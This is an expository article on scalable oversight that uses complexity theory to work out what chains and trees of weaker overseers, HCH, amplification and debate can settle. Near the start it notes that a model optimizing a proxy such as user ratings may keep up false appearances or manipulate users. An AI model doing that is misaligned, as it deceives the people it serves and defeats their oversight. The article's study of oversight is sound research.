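# What chains and trees of weaker overseers can solve

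## What does it mean to delegate a question to a weaker overseer?

Scalable oversight is the branch of AI safety research on how people can supervise AI systems on tasks too hard for people to judge unaided. In this literature, an overseer is a person or a model that answers questions, or judges a system's answers, with limited effort. Several proposals let the overseer break up a hard question and pass parts of it to other overseers, who have less help to call on and may pass parts of their own questions further down. Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them, can be used to determine which questions such an arrangement can settle.

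The need to delegate arises in training a machine-learning system, which improves by following a signal such as a score or a correct label. The rules of Go supply a score, and a person can label photographs. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) addresses tasks where neither source works, such as setting economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network. Its example is choosing between two designs for a public transit system. A person's snap judgement may be far from the best one, and evidence of how a transit system performs in the long run takes ten years to arrive. Engineers can instead use a proxy they know how to measure, such as reported user satisfaction, but a model that optimizes the proxy hard enough may learn to keep up false appearances or manipulate users into giving high ratings.

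In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which sets out Google DeepMind's plans, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) expect supervision to get harder as the gap between system and overseer widens, so they intend to use AI systems for part of the oversight. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) describes hierarchies in which agents supervise other agents, with a human at the top. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels (2025) analysed a chain in which trusted models oversee a stronger model, which then becomes trusted and helps to oversee the next.

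### Levels, chains and trees

An overseer who works alone is at level 0, and an overseer at any higher level *k* may ask questions of overseers at level *k*−1. The same person could work at every level. Level *k*−1 is weaker than level *k* only because it has one fewer layer of help beneath it. The questions and answers passed between levels are called messages. The depth is the number of levels between the first question and the overseers who answer alone.

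If each overseer puts at most one question to the level below, the delegation is a chain. If an overseer may put two or more, it is a tree. Take a family that leaves home at 9:00 and wants to know when it will reach a wedding, travelling by bus, train, a second train and a taxi. Each overseer has time to look up one leg of the journey. A chain can handle the question like this:

```
Level 3   When do we reach the wedding?                11:35
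   |
Level 2   When do we reach the last station?           11:15
   |
Level 1   When do we reach the junction?               10:15
   |
Level 0   When does the 9:00 bus reach the station?     9:20
```

The questions go down and the times come back up. The overseer at level 1 hears "9:20", finds the next train and replies "10:15", and so on to the top, where the last overseer adds the taxi ride. A tree can settle the same question by cutting the journey in half:

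```
Level 2               When do we reach the wedding?  11:35
                     /                             \
Level 1   Leaving home at 9:00,          Leaving the junction at 10:15,
          when at the junction?          when at the wedding?
          10:15                          11:35
          /         \                    /          \
Level 0  bus        train               train        taxi
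         9:20       10:15               11:15        11:35
```

The overseer at the top cannot write the second question until it has the first answer, because the second question includes the time 10:15 from that answer. Complexity theorists call such queries adaptive. If the family had wanted the total fare, the overseer could have written both questions in advance, and the queries would have been parallel.

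The chain uses four overseers at depth 3, and the tree uses seven at depth 2. The gap grows very fast with depth. At depth 50, a chain has 51 overseers, while a tree with two questions per overseer has 2⁵¹ − 1, which is more than two quadrillion. Nobody can hire that many people, so the practical proposals train a model to take their place.

### HCH and amplification

The ideal behind these proposals is called HCH, a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH". In *Humans Consulting HCH*, Paul Christiano (2018) imagined a person, Hugh, who has a question-answering machine. The machine answers every question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. So Hugh consults a copy of himself, who consults another copy, and so on without end.

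In the comments on the post, cousin_it objected that a definition of this kind may have many solutions, some of them strange. For example, if Hugh repeats whatever the machine replies, then a machine that always replies "yes" and one that always replies "no" both fit the definition. Building from the bottom removes the ambiguity. HCH of depth 0 is Hugh alone, and HCH of depth *k* is Hugh with access to HCH of depth *k*−1. These depths are the levels of the delegation model, with the same human at each level.

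Iterated amplification, the training method that Christiano and colleagues proposed, approximates HCH with a single model. Write *H* for the overseer and *X* for the model. *H* receives a question, puts a subquestion to *X*, reads the reply, puts another, and after a fixed number of subquestions composes an answer to the original question. *H* and the copies of *X* that help make up a combined system, Amplify^H(*X*), and the engineers train *X* to predict what the combined system answers. Then they repeat the procedure with the improved *X*. (To save the expert's time they also train a second model to imitate *H*, whose job is only to choose subquestions and combine replies.)

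At the start, *X* replies at random, so the combined system is about as good as *H* alone, and *X* learns to answer the questions that *H* can answer unaided. *H* can then use *X*'s answers to handle slightly harder questions, which *X* learns to answer next. In an idealized run, where *X* copies its target perfectly in every round, *X* reaches level 0 after the first round, level 1 after the second, and one level higher after each later round.

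In each round, *H* breaks up the question only once, and *X* stands in for all the levels below because its answers already reflect the earlier rounds, so no round builds the whole tree. During training, a chain and a tree therefore differ only in how many questions the overseer asks the model each time. Christiano and colleagues discard the decomposition when training ends, and the finished model may reach its answers in a completely different way.

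In a 2019 forum discussion, recorded in *All of Liam Donovan's Comments + Replies*, Donovan supposed that every amplification procedure approximates HCH, and that HCH is itself a tree. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher, disagreed, saying that if the overseer can ask only one question of one subagent, the procedure approximates a "linear HCH" instead. The canonical versions of amplification do aim to approximate the tree. In the experiments of Christiano and colleagues, one pass of the combined system took between 3 and 10 calls to the model. One of their test tasks was to find where an item lands after the same shuffle is applied many times. The overseer, a hand-written algorithm, asks where the item lands after half of the shuffles, and then where the item in that position lands after the same number again. A linear version could ask one question, about where the item lands after all but the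 last shuffle, and then perform that shuffle itself.

### Replacing the person with an algorithm

Proving anything about what such schemes can settle requires a precise stand-in for the human. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, replaced the human with an arbitrary polynomial-time algorithm, meaning a procedure whose number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³. They put no limit on the trained models' computing power, so that only the supervision limits the scheme, and then worked out which class of problems the scheme settles. Their own scheme was debate, in which two AI systems argue and a weaker judge decides which one argued for the right answer. They showed that debate reaches the class PSPACE under optimal play, that is, if the trained systems do as well as possible on their training objective.

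Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) still use this method in *Debate is efficient with your time*. They keep the powerful debaters and the limited judge, and count how many bits of a debate the judge has to read.

Irving and colleagues describe their results as analogies, so the substitution shouldn't be taken too literally. A commenter on a later forum post pointed out that a person can solve satisfiability puzzles with fewer than ten clauses, although the general problem is one of the hardest in its class, but cannot multiply a trillion numbers together, although that takes only polynomial time. Complexity classes describe how effort grows as questions get longer, whereas people have a fixed amount of time and attention. We therefore can't use a class to list the questions a given person could handle. Classes are more useful for comparing how much different ways of arranging the same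 limited overseers can add.

### The classes

These classes contain decision problems, which are families of yes-or-no questions. Questions about Boolean formulas give examples for most of the classes. A Boolean formula joins variables, each either true or false, with "and", "or" and "not".

**P** is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time. One example is checking whether a formula is true, given a value for every variable. An overseer modelled as a polynomial-time procedure can answer such questions alone, and a model could learn to answer them by imitating the overseer.

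**NP** is the class of problems where a "yes" has a proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. The standard example is satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether any setting of a formula's variables makes it true. With 300 variables there are 2³⁰⁰ settings, too many to try, but checking any one of them is quick. In oversight, a strong system performs the search step by picking, from very many candidates, the one the overseer scores highest. Irving and colleagues match this case to reinforcement learning, in which a model produces what the human could not have produced and the human only judges the result.

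The **polynomial hierarchy** extends NP to problems with a fixed number of alternating "there is" and "for all" choices, followed by a polynomial-time check. For example, an engineer who wants to shrink a circuit faces a second-level problem if she needs to know whether there is a circuit with at most 100 gates that agrees with the present one for all inputs. Proposing a smaller circuit does not prove that it works, because it could differ from the present one on a single input, and there may be exponentially many inputs to check.

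**PSPACE** is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The standard example is deciding whether a quantified Boolean formula is true. Such a formula has "there is" or "for all" in front of each variable, with no fixed limit on how often the two alternate. Their order matters. "For all *y* there is an *x* that differs from *y*" is true, because one can choose *x* after seeing *y*. "There is an *x* that differs from all *y*" is false, because *y* can take the same value as any chosen *x*. One can read any such formula as a game in which two players take turns setting the variables, one trying to make it true and the other trying to make it false. The formula is true exactly if the player trying to make it true can win against every reply. An algorithm can explore the lines of play one after another and reuse the same memory,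 since it needs to remember only the current line, but this may take exponential time.

**EXP** is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve in exponential time, meaning 2 to the power of some polynomial in the length of the input. One example is deciding whether a given program answers "yes" within *k* steps, where *k* is written in ordinary digits. Writing 10³⁰ takes only 31 digits, but no computer could run that many steps. Unlike a PSPACE computation, this program may also use an exponential amount of memory.

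Each of these classes contains the ones before it. Complexity theorists expect all the containments to be strict, and a classical theorem shows that EXP is strictly larger than P.

An **oracle** is a source that answers questions of a fixed kind in one step and whose workings nobody can inspect. An oracle for satisfiability answers only whether a formula has a satisfying assignment, but a polynomial-time algorithm can use it to find one. The algorithm asks whether the formula stays satisfiable with the first variable set to true, fixes that variable accordingly, and moves on to the next. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) treats human judgement as an oracle, which is natural because nobody can inspect how a person's judgements are computed.

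The delegation model has the same form. An overseer at level *k* is a polynomial-time procedure with level *k*−1 as its oracle. The time limit also restricts the length of messages, because an overseer cannot read or write more text than its number of steps allows. Schemes that let a short message point to a long text stored elsewhere avoid this restriction and are far more powerful. *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, from Ought, a research organisation that tested such schemes, notes that recursion with pointers can carry out any computation.

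### Reaching a class

*Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, a 2020 forum post by Evan Hubinger, fully defines what it means for a scheme to reach a complexity class. Hubinger treats the human as a polynomial-time procedure that may consult the model as an oracle during training, and assumes that training can produce models of any strength. The scheme reaches a class if, for every problem in the class, the human has some strategy under which every optimal model answers that problem correctly.

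The order of the quantifiers matters because the strategy may differ from problem to problem. A scheme that reaches PSPACE therefore need not have a single judge who can handle every PSPACE question, and someone must first find the right strategy for each problem.

Such a result is also a lower bound, because Hubinger's proofs show that a scheme settles at least the problems in a class and leave open whether it settles more. Hubinger later raised the bound for HCH without pointers from PSPACE to EXP in *Weak HCH accesses EXP*, by finding a better strategy for the human without changing HCH itself.

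The definition requires only that the answer be right if the model is optimal. The human doesn't have to be able to confirm the answer, so their trust in it depends on how well they believe training went. This is a much weaker requirement than what most people would mean by checking.

### Settling a question and supervising a system

Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* that research on scalable oversight has mostly studied one of its two tasks, checking that a trained system computes the right function, and has largely ignored the other, designing a training process that teaches the system that function. A delegation scheme settles a question if the overseers, following their rules, reach the right answer under the best possible play. Supervising a system means using such verdicts to produce a model that answers well. Proving that a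 scheme settles a question does not show that it can supervise a system, because a winning strategy can exist without any training run finding it.

Satisfiability is a simple example of the gap. Suppose a formula has a satisfying assignment, but the model has not learned to find it. The overseer would recognize the assignment if the model produced it, but it sees only a failed attempt, which looks the same as a failed attempt on an unsatisfiable formula. Even though the overseer checks every assignment correctly, the model learns only that its guess on this formula was wrong.

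When the overseers do their work also matters. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), much research on scalable oversight uses the overseer to produce training signals, whereas at deployment the overseer is often one person deciding whether to accept one model's answer. Debate and amplification are used mainly during training. Irving and colleagues note that after training, the debaters can stop once they have stated their answers, and an amplified model replies without showing any subquestions. The user then gets an answer with no chain or tree to inspect, and has to rely on the training having worked.

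## What can a chain solve if each overseer asks one question?

A chain with polynomially many levels solves only the problems in P, which an overseer could already solve alone. A chain with exponentially many levels solves exactly the problems in PSPACE. Both results assume that every message stays short and that all overseers follow the same polynomial-time procedure, which may take the level number into account. (If every level had a procedure of its own, someone could hide the answers to hard questions in the procedures.)

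### Polynomial depth

Level *k* receives a question *q*ₖ and sends back an answer *a*ₖ. An overseer writes its one question before it sees any reply, so *q*ₖ₋₁ depends only on *q*ₖ, and *a*ₖ depends only on *q*ₖ and *a*ₖ₋₁.

One algorithm can therefore simulate the whole chain. It starts with the original question at level *d*, then computes and stores each question in turn down to *q*₀. It answers *q*₀ as level 0 would and goes back up, combining each reply with the stored question of the level above. If every overseer takes at most *p*(*n*) steps, where *n* is the length of the original question, the algorithm takes roughly (*d*+1) · *p*(*n*) steps. This is polynomial whenever *d* and *p* are, so the problem is in P.

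Short chains can still be useful in practice, because they multiply the fixed amount of time a real person has, even though any fixed multiple of polynomial time is still polynomial. Iteration, the simplest of Ought's schemes with more than one worker, is a chain. Each worker has 15 minutes and receives the original task, the number of calls remaining and the previous worker's notes. A hundred workers would provide 25 hours of thinking, if each can read the notes and write new ones in the time allowed.

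The bound *p*(*n*) has to be a polynomial in the length of the *original* question. It is tempting to give each overseer time polynomial in the length of the question it receives, but then the result fails. Suppose each overseer copies its question and pads it with blanks to twice the length. Copying and padding are quick, so nobody exceeds the limit, but after *d* levels the question has *n* · 2ᵈ symbols. If *n* is 100 and *d* is 50, that is about 10¹⁷ symbols. The overseer at level 0 may now take time polynomial in this enormous length, which is enough to run an exponential-time algorithm on the original question at the front of the padding. With polynomially many levels, such a chain could solve every problem in EXP, although all but one of its overseers only add blanks. Replies can grow in the same way as they travel up, so the bound must cover them too. (At a constant depth the looser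 rule does no harm, since a polynomial of a polynomial is still a polynomial.)

### Exponential depth: reaching PSPACE

A chain can be very long even if its messages are short, because a level number as large as 2ⁿ takes only about *n* bits to write down. A proof in Hubinger's *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* can be used for such chains, although the post is about HCH in general. The post distinguishes weak HCH, in which questions and answers are plain text, from strong HCH, in which they may also contain pointers to text stored elsewhere. In weak HCH a polynomial-time human can write only polynomially long messages, and Hubinger's first result is that weak HCH reaches PSPACE.

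In the proof, the humans simulate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. The machine has a tape divided into cells with one symbol in each, a head over one of the cells, and a state from a short fixed list. At every step, the current state and the symbol under the head determine which symbol the machine writes, which state it enters and which way the head moves. The state, the head's position and the contents of the tape make up the machine's configuration. Every problem in PSPACE has a Turing machine that solves it on a tape of polynomial length, so a configuration fits into one message.

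The human follows two rules:

1. Given the original question, ask about the machine's starting configuration and return the reply.
2. Given a configuration, work out the next one. If the machine has now accepted or rejected, answer accordingly. Otherwise, ask about the new configuration and return the reply.

Looking up the next state takes constant time and copying the tape takes polynomial time, so a polynomial-time human can follow both rules. Hubinger proves by induction on the number of steps left before the machine halts that the answers are right. If one step is left, the human sees the outcome directly. If more are left, the human asks about a configuration one step closer to halting, and the reply is correct by the induction hypothesis.

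HCH would allow each human to ask many questions, but in this proof each human advances the machine by one step and asks one question. The delegation is therefore a chain with as many levels as the machine has steps. *Lecture 10* (Rao, 2018) shows that a machine that uses *s* cells has at most 2^O(*s*) configurations, meaning 2 to the power of some constant times *s*. If the machine ran for more steps than that, it would repeat a configuration and loop forever. So an exponentially deep chain is enough for any problem in PSPACE.

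Almost everyone in this chain only repeats the reply from below, as Hugh did in the objection that HCH may have many solutions. Here the answer is fixed because the questions eventually reach a human who sees the Turing machine halt. An optimal model could give any reply about a configuration from which the machine never halts, but the machine never reaches such a configuration from its real start.

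Hubinger uses the same chain for two related training schemes. In approval-based amplification, the human scores the model's answers instead of demonstrating better ones. In recursive reward modelling, people evaluate a system with the help of other systems they trained the same way. In both schemes, the human can work out what they would have answered with the model's help and score the model by how close it comes to that. The highest-scoring model then gives exactly those answers, so both schemes also reach PSPACE. The best earlier result for recursive reward modelling was NP.

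One commenter found these proofs less convincing than the one for debate, because nobody expects amplification to work by simulating Turing machines. That objection seems fair. They show that PSPACE problems can be solved with short messages and simple steps, but they don't show a person how to split up a question about public transit.

### Exponential depth: no more than PSPACE

Hubinger proved only a lower bound. The following derivation shows that an exponentially deep chain can do no more, even if its overseers do something cleverer with a reply than repeat it, because any such chain can be simulated in polynomial memory.

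On the way down, the algorithm stores only the current question and its level, because each question determines the next. On the way up, it needs *q*ₖ to turn *a*ₖ₋₁ into *a*ₖ, but it no longer has *q*ₖ, and storing exponentially many questions would take exponential memory. It therefore recovers *q*ₖ by starting from the original question and running down to level *k* again. It then computes *a*ₖ, discards *a*ₖ₋₁ and starts from the top once more to find *q*ₖ₊₁. At any moment it holds one question, one reply, two counters and the scratch work of a single overseer, all of polynomial size. Rao uses the same method to compute one function of another function's output in little memory, by recomputing each symbol of that output whenever it is needed.

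Take the rule *x* → 3*x*+1 mod 8, which multiplies a number by 3, adds 1 and keeps the remainder after division by 8. Starting at 0, it produces 0, 1, 4, 5 and then 0 again. Suppose someone wants the sum of the first four values, and each overseer has time to apply the rule once and do one addition:

```
          Question                               Reply
Level 3   The value is 0, with 3 more to come.   0 + 10 = 10
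Level 2   The value is 1, with 2 more to come.   1 +  9 = 10
Level 1   The value is 4, with 1 more to come.   4 +  5 =  9
Level 0   The value is 5, with none to come.     5
```

When the simulation reaches the bottom, it has the reply 5 but no longer stores the 4 that it needs at level 1. It starts again at 0, applies the rule twice to get back to 4, and adds 5 to make 9. For level 2 it starts at 0 again, applies the rule once to get 1, and adds that to make 10. At level 3 it adds the original 0. Recomputing works for any way of combining a question with a reply, although in this example an overseer could have kept a running total on the way down instead.

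Eight possible values are easy to list, but a state of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible values, and the chain may have up to 2ⁿ links. For *n* = 50, a full list would take up about 7 petabytes, while the recomputing algorithm needs only a few hundred bits plus scratch work. However, it applies the rule about 2⁹⁹ times instead of 2⁵⁰. Both numbers are too large to be practical, but PSPACE limits only memory.

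Some rules can be solved without such a long chain. Applying 3*x*+1 *k* times, starting from 0, gives the remainder of (3ᵏ − 1)/2, which a computer can find quickly even if *k* has hundreds of digits. But the rule could also be one step of a Turing machine with a polynomially long tape. If a computer could quickly skip to the result of step *k* for every rule of that kind, P would equal PSPACE, which complexity theorists do not expect.

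The two bounds together imply that passing answers back up the chain adds nothing to what exponentially deep chains can solve. Hubinger's chain would still solve everything in PSPACE if each overseer stopped after asking its question and the last one reported directly to the top. Making the chain more than exponentially deep doesn't help either. There are only exponentially many messages of polynomial length, so a longer chain would repeat a question, and overseers that follow the same procedure would then loop. Hubinger's questions each contain a whole tape, but a few bits per message are enough if each overseer also sees the original question and its own level number.

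The upper bound also explains why overseers make several calls each in Hubinger's later proof in *Weak HCH accesses EXP*. Unless PSPACE equals EXP, no strategy with one call per overseer and messages of this length could solve every problem in EXP.

### Pointers to longer text

Some questions are too long for any single overseer to read. As Ought points out, a scheme that passes all information explicitly would fail at sorting a list of a million elements, because the list would not fit into the first worker's message. With pointers, a worker can open the parts they need and pass on the rest unopened. (In Ought's account, strong HCH also lets an overseer send follow-up messages to the same helper, but Hubinger's proof needs only the pointers.)

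Hubinger's proof for strong HCH changes how the overseers write down the tape. They store it as two linked lists, one for each side of the machine's head, both starting next to the head. Each entry holds one symbol and a pointer to the next entry. If the machine writes a symbol and moves right, the overseer adds an entry with that symbol to the front of the left-hand list and follows one pointer to read the first entry of the right-hand list. This takes the same small amount of work however long the tape is. Apart from that, the overseer only copies the original problem, so the total effort grows in proportion to *n*.

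Since the tape can now have any length, the overseers can simulate any Turing machine that eventually halts. Strong HCH can therefore solve every decidable problem, meaning every problem that some algorithm answers correctly in finite time. Each overseer still makes only one call, so a chain is enough. Ought had outlined the same construction, with one machine step per worker and the tape as a linked list, and noted that it works for iteration as well as recursion. A chain with pointers that always ends can't solve undecidable problems, because an algorithm could carry out all of its steps.

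The class expands from PSPACE to all decidable problems because the text store can grow without limit as the chain gets longer, not because any overseer becomes more capable. At polynomial depth, pointers don't enlarge the class. Polynomially many overseers with *p*(*n*) steps each can write and open only a polynomial amount of text in total, so one polynomial-time algorithm can keep the store and do all the overseers' work.

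### Context windows

The PSPACE result has a modern version for language models. Most language models are transformers, a type of neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A transformer can take into account only a stretch of recent text, called its context window. *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (Li and Wang, 2025) proves that transformers with a polynomially long window, and no limit on how many tokens of reasoning they write before answering, solve exactly the problems in PSPACE. More precisely, with a window of length *s*(*n*), at least as long as the input, they solve exactly the problems that a Turing machine can solve with memory proportional to *s*(*n*). The size of the transformer does not depend on the length of the input.

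We can think of each token as the work of one overseer, who receives the window and passes it on slightly changed. To show that such a model can't solve problems outside PSPACE, Li and Wang simulate it on a Turing machine that stores only the current window. The machine computes the next token, adds it and deletes the oldest one.

The other direction requires a transformer that can simulate a Turing machine even though it can't overwrite a token. The proof uses a Post machine, which stores its data in a queue, removing symbols from the front and adding them at the back. A context window behaves like a queue, since the oldest token drops out whenever a new one comes in. The transformer keeps the tape in the window and copies it token by token, making the one necessary change. Simulating *t* steps on *s* cells takes about *t* · *s* tokens, because the whole tape has to pass through the window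 for every step.

A follow-up paper, *Efficient Turing Machine Simulation with Transformers* (Li and Wang, 2025), reduces the number of tokens needed for each machine step from about *s* to about *s*ᶜ, where *c* can be made arbitrarily small by adding layers and attention heads (the components that look up earlier tokens). For a machine with two tapes and a model whose layers times heads equal 6,000, a realistic figure for a large model, *c* is 0.002. The class of solvable problems stays the same, since the number of machine steps may still be exponential. If the model may write only polynomially many tokens, it can solve only problems in P, just like a chain of polynomial depth. All of these theorems concern what a transformer with suitable weights can compute, not whether training would find those weights.

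A model can also manage its context by deleting reasoning it no longer needs. In *PENCIL*, Yang, Srebro and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to mark where a piece of reasoning begins and ends, so that a fixed rule can erase the reasoning and keep the result. If the result is itself a new question, it replaces the old one. Programmers call this tail recursion, and Hubinger's overseers do it when they pass on a configuration and have nothing to add to the reply. On a logic puzzle with five houses and five kinds of attribute, erasing finished reasoning reduced the longest text the model had to keep in its window from 151,192 tokens to 7,705, and tail recursion reduced it further to 3,335.

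Another common method is summarization, in which the model periodically condenses its reasoning and continues from the summary alone. Each summary works like a question in a chain. With a window of length *S*(*n*), a model that summarizes can solve every problem that needs *S*(*n*) memory, and Yang, Srebro and Li (2026) proved in *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* that no other way of managing a single context can do better. Their models get past this limit by calling fresh copies of themselves to arbitrary depth, and one context can make several calls.

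## How much must each overseer in a chain pass on?

Passing on three bits is enough, even for problems in PSPACE, if every overseer also sees the original question and its own position in the chain. This result builds on a theorem about Boolean formulas that David Barrington proved in the 1980s.

### Counting with five symbols

Suppose a chain has to decide whether most of *n* bits are 1. The obvious method is to pass on a running count, which takes about 10 bits for a thousand inputs. Barrington (1986), in *Bounded Width Branching Programs*, proved that a chain of polynomial length can do it with only five possible messages. This disproved a 1983 conjecture by Borodin, Dolev, Fich and Paul that a chain limited to a constant number of possible messages would have to be exponentially long. To show why the conjecture had seemed plausible, Barrington described a chimpanzee who knows a handful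 of symbols, sees one black or white square at a time and follows a long list of instructions. It is hard to believe that the chimpanzee could count the black squares this way.

Each overseer carries out one instruction, which specifies one bit of the original question and two rules for changing a state, one for each value of the bit. The state is a number from 1 to 5. The overseer receives the current state, looks up the bit, applies the matching rule and passes the new state down the chain. The last overseer determines the verdict from the final state, and the others pass it back up unchanged.

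By Barrington's theorem, any formula of depth *d* (one with "and"s and "or"s nested at most *d* deep) can be converted into a chain of at most 4ᵈ such overseers. If *d* grows like the logarithm of *n*, as it does for the majority question, 4ᵈ is polynomial in *n*.

### The AND of two bits

All the rules are permutations, which means that no two states ever change into the same one. The permutation (1 2 3 4 5) changes 1 to 2, 2 to 3, 3 to 4, 4 to 5, and 5 back to 1. In the same notation, (1 3 5 4 2) changes 1 to 3, 3 to 5, 5 to 4, 4 to 2, and 2 back to 1. Call the first one σ and the second one τ. Four overseers can then compute "*x* and *y*":

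1. If *x* is 1, apply σ.
2. If *y* is 1, apply τ.
3. If *x* is 1, undo σ.
4. If *y* is 1, undo τ.

An overseer whose bit is 0 passes on the state unchanged. If *x* is 0, only the second and fourth overseers do anything, and they cancel out. If *y* is 0, the first and third cancel out. If both bits are 1, nothing cancels, because applying σ and then τ is different from applying τ and then σ. The four steps together then amount to the permutation (1 3 2 5 4), which group theorists call the commutator of σ and τ. A chain that starts in state 1 goes through these states:

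| *x* | *y* | Start | After overseer 1 | After overseer 2 | After overseer 3 | After overseer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 3 |

The final state is 3 if both bits are 1, and 1 otherwise.

Two overseers could compute an AND more simply, with two states, "no 0 so far" and "found a 0". But that method needs another state for every layer of nesting, because the overseers who work on an inner part of a formula must also keep track of the result so far for the outer part. Barrington's method uses the same five states at every layer.

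Suppose two formulas *A* and *B* each have a chain that applies a five-cycle (a permutation that moves all five states in a single loop) if the formula is true and leaves the state alone if it is false. Renaming the states turns any five-cycle into any other without making the chain longer. So, for suitably chosen five-cycles σ and τ, the overseers can run *A*'s chain with σ, *B*'s chain with τ, *A*'s chain with the inverse of σ, and *B*'s chain with the inverse of τ. Together these form a chain for "*A* and *B*" that also applies a five-cycle or does nothing, so it can be used in the same way to build larger formulas. Each layer makes the chain four times as long, which gives the factor of 4ᵈ.

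"Not" requires no extra overseers. To negate *A*, the last overseer in *A*'s chain also applies the inverse of the five-cycle, whatever its bit is. The chain then does nothing if *A* is true and applies the inverse cycle if *A* is false. "*A* or *B*" is then "not (not *A* and not *B*)".

For a balanced formula of size *s*, 4ᵈ is about *s*². *Subquadratic Simulations of Balanced Formulae by Branching Programs* (Cai and Lipton, 1994) shortened the chain to about *s* to the power 1.811.

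Barrington also proved the converse. Each overseer's action is a function from five states to five states. A circuit can combine the functions of neighbouring overseers in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, so the number of layers grows only logarithmically with the chain's length. Polynomially long chains of this kind therefore solve exactly the problems in NC¹, the part of NC that circuits of logarithmic depth can solve.

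### Why five?

The nesting works because the commutator of two five-cycles can be another five-cycle. With fewer than five states, nested commutators eventually give only the identity, the permutation that changes nothing. For three states, every commutator is either a three-cycle or the identity. Three-cycles on the same three states can be applied in either order with the same result, so a commutator of commutators is always the identity. For four states, this happens one layer later. Groups in which repeated commutators always end at the identity are called solvable, and Barrington showed that any finite group that is not solvable could replace the permutations of five states.

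So this method fails for three or four states, but another might work. According to Balaji, Krebs and Limaye (2014), chains with three states and only permutations as rules need exponential length even for the AND of *n* bits. They knew of no such bound for four states, although researchers widely conjectured that four could not cover all of NC¹. If the rules may also merge two states into one, AND needs only two states. Barrington knew that at polynomial length, two states are too few for majority even with merging, and five are enough.

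### Three bits for PSPACE

Cai and Furst extended this to quantified Boolean formulas in 1991. Such a formula is equivalent to a very large ordinary formula, since "for all *y*" is an AND of the cases *y* = 0 and *y* = 1, and "there is an *x*" is an OR. With *n* quantifiers, the large formula has 2ⁿ cases, but its ANDs and ORs are nested only *n* deep. Barrington's construction turns this formula into a chain of 4ⁿ overseers (about 10³⁰ for 50 variables), each of whom checks one case in polynomial time.

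Nobody could write out a list of instructions that long, but each overseer can work out its own instruction from its position. The chain is divided into quarters, each quarter is divided into quarters, and so on, with one level for each variable. At each level, the first and third quarters handle the case where that level's variable is 0, and the second and fourth handle the case where it is 1.

For example, the formula "for all *y* there is an *x* that differs from *y*" needs 16 overseers. Overseer 7 is in the second quarter of the chain (overseers 5 to 8), so *y* is 1. It is third within that quarter, so *x* is 0. It checks that 0 differs from 1 and applies its permutation, which its position also determines.

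Five states fit into three bits, so a chain of exponentially many polynomial-time overseers can solve every problem in PSPACE if each overseer passes on three bits. It can't solve more, because the recomputing algorithm for exponentially deep chains works here too.

This result depends heavily on each overseer knowing its position in the chain. A position number up to 4ⁿ takes 2*n* bits to write down, so if the overseers had to pass it along, their messages would no longer be short. But the number goes up by one at each step whatever the question is, so it contains no information about the overseers' progress, and an outside clock could supply it.

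### Bottleneck machines

Göller and Lohrey (2009), in *Branching-time model checking of one-counter processes*, call the general idea serializability. A problem is serializable if exponentially many stages can solve it, each receiving the input, its own number and a constant number of bits from the stage before. They use this to show that checking certain properties of programs with a single counter is PSPACE-hard. The counter tracks the stage number, and the program's few control states hold the bits.

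Hertrampf and colleagues showed in 1993 that the stages can be much weaker than polynomial-time procedures. Constant-depth circuits whose gates may read any number of inputs are enough, although they can't tell whether the number of 1s in a string is odd. Vollmer's *A Generalized Quantifier Concept in Computational Complexity Theory* sketches the proof, which makes the stage number long enough to encode a complete record of one computation path. The stage then only has to check the record, which is easier than carrying out the computation. If the number doesn't encode a valid record, the stage passes on its message unchanged.

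The same model can be described as a single machine that periodically erases everything except a small "safe storage" and a counter of how often it has erased. The Complexity Zoo, an online catalogue of complexity classes, lists these bottleneck machines under *SFk*, where *k* is the number of values the storage can hold. With five values, the machines can solve exactly the problems in PSPACE. With two, a machine can solve every problem in NP by trying all possible proofs and remembering only whether one has worked. It can also find out whether the number of valid proofs is odd by flipping the stored bit each time it finds one. With four, the machines can solve at most the problems in a class built from a fixed number of layers of counting modulo 2 and modulo 3, plus some randomness, so four values could be enough for PSPACE only if that class contains all of it.

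How the overseers can change the messages matters more than how many messages are possible. In the results that Vollmer surveys, exponentially long chains reach PSPACE if the changes include a group that is not solvable. If all the groups are solvable, the chains reach no further than the polynomial hierarchy extended with counting modulo fixed numbers, even with a million possible messages. If repeating a change never takes the messages round in a loop, the chains solve exactly the problems in the polynomial hierarchy. This fits the simple method for AND, which needed one more state per layer, so a fixed number of states can handle a fixed number of alternations between "there is" and "for all".

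In 1997, Hertrampf gave exact descriptions of several classes of bottleneck machines that, according to *An Introduction to Query Order*, researchers had long been unable to describe exactly. Galota and Vollmer (2003), in *Functions Computable in Polynomial Space*, extended the approach from yes-or-no questions to questions whose answers are whole numbers. Their machines output 3×3 matrices with entries −1, 0 and 1 instead of permutations.

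### Message size in polynomially long chains

Polynomial-time overseers gain nothing from a polynomially long chain, whatever the size of its messages. Message size does matter if the overseers do simple work. Suppose that each bit an overseer passes on depends on only a constant number of the bits it can see, and that its position determines which bits these are and what it does with them. The chain then solves these classes:

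| Message size | If a procedure with logarithmic memory can write the rules | If the rules can be anything |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | NC¹ (with circuits from a procedure of the same kind) | NC¹ with arbitrary circuits |
| Logarithmic | L | L with advice |
| Polynomial | P | P with advice |

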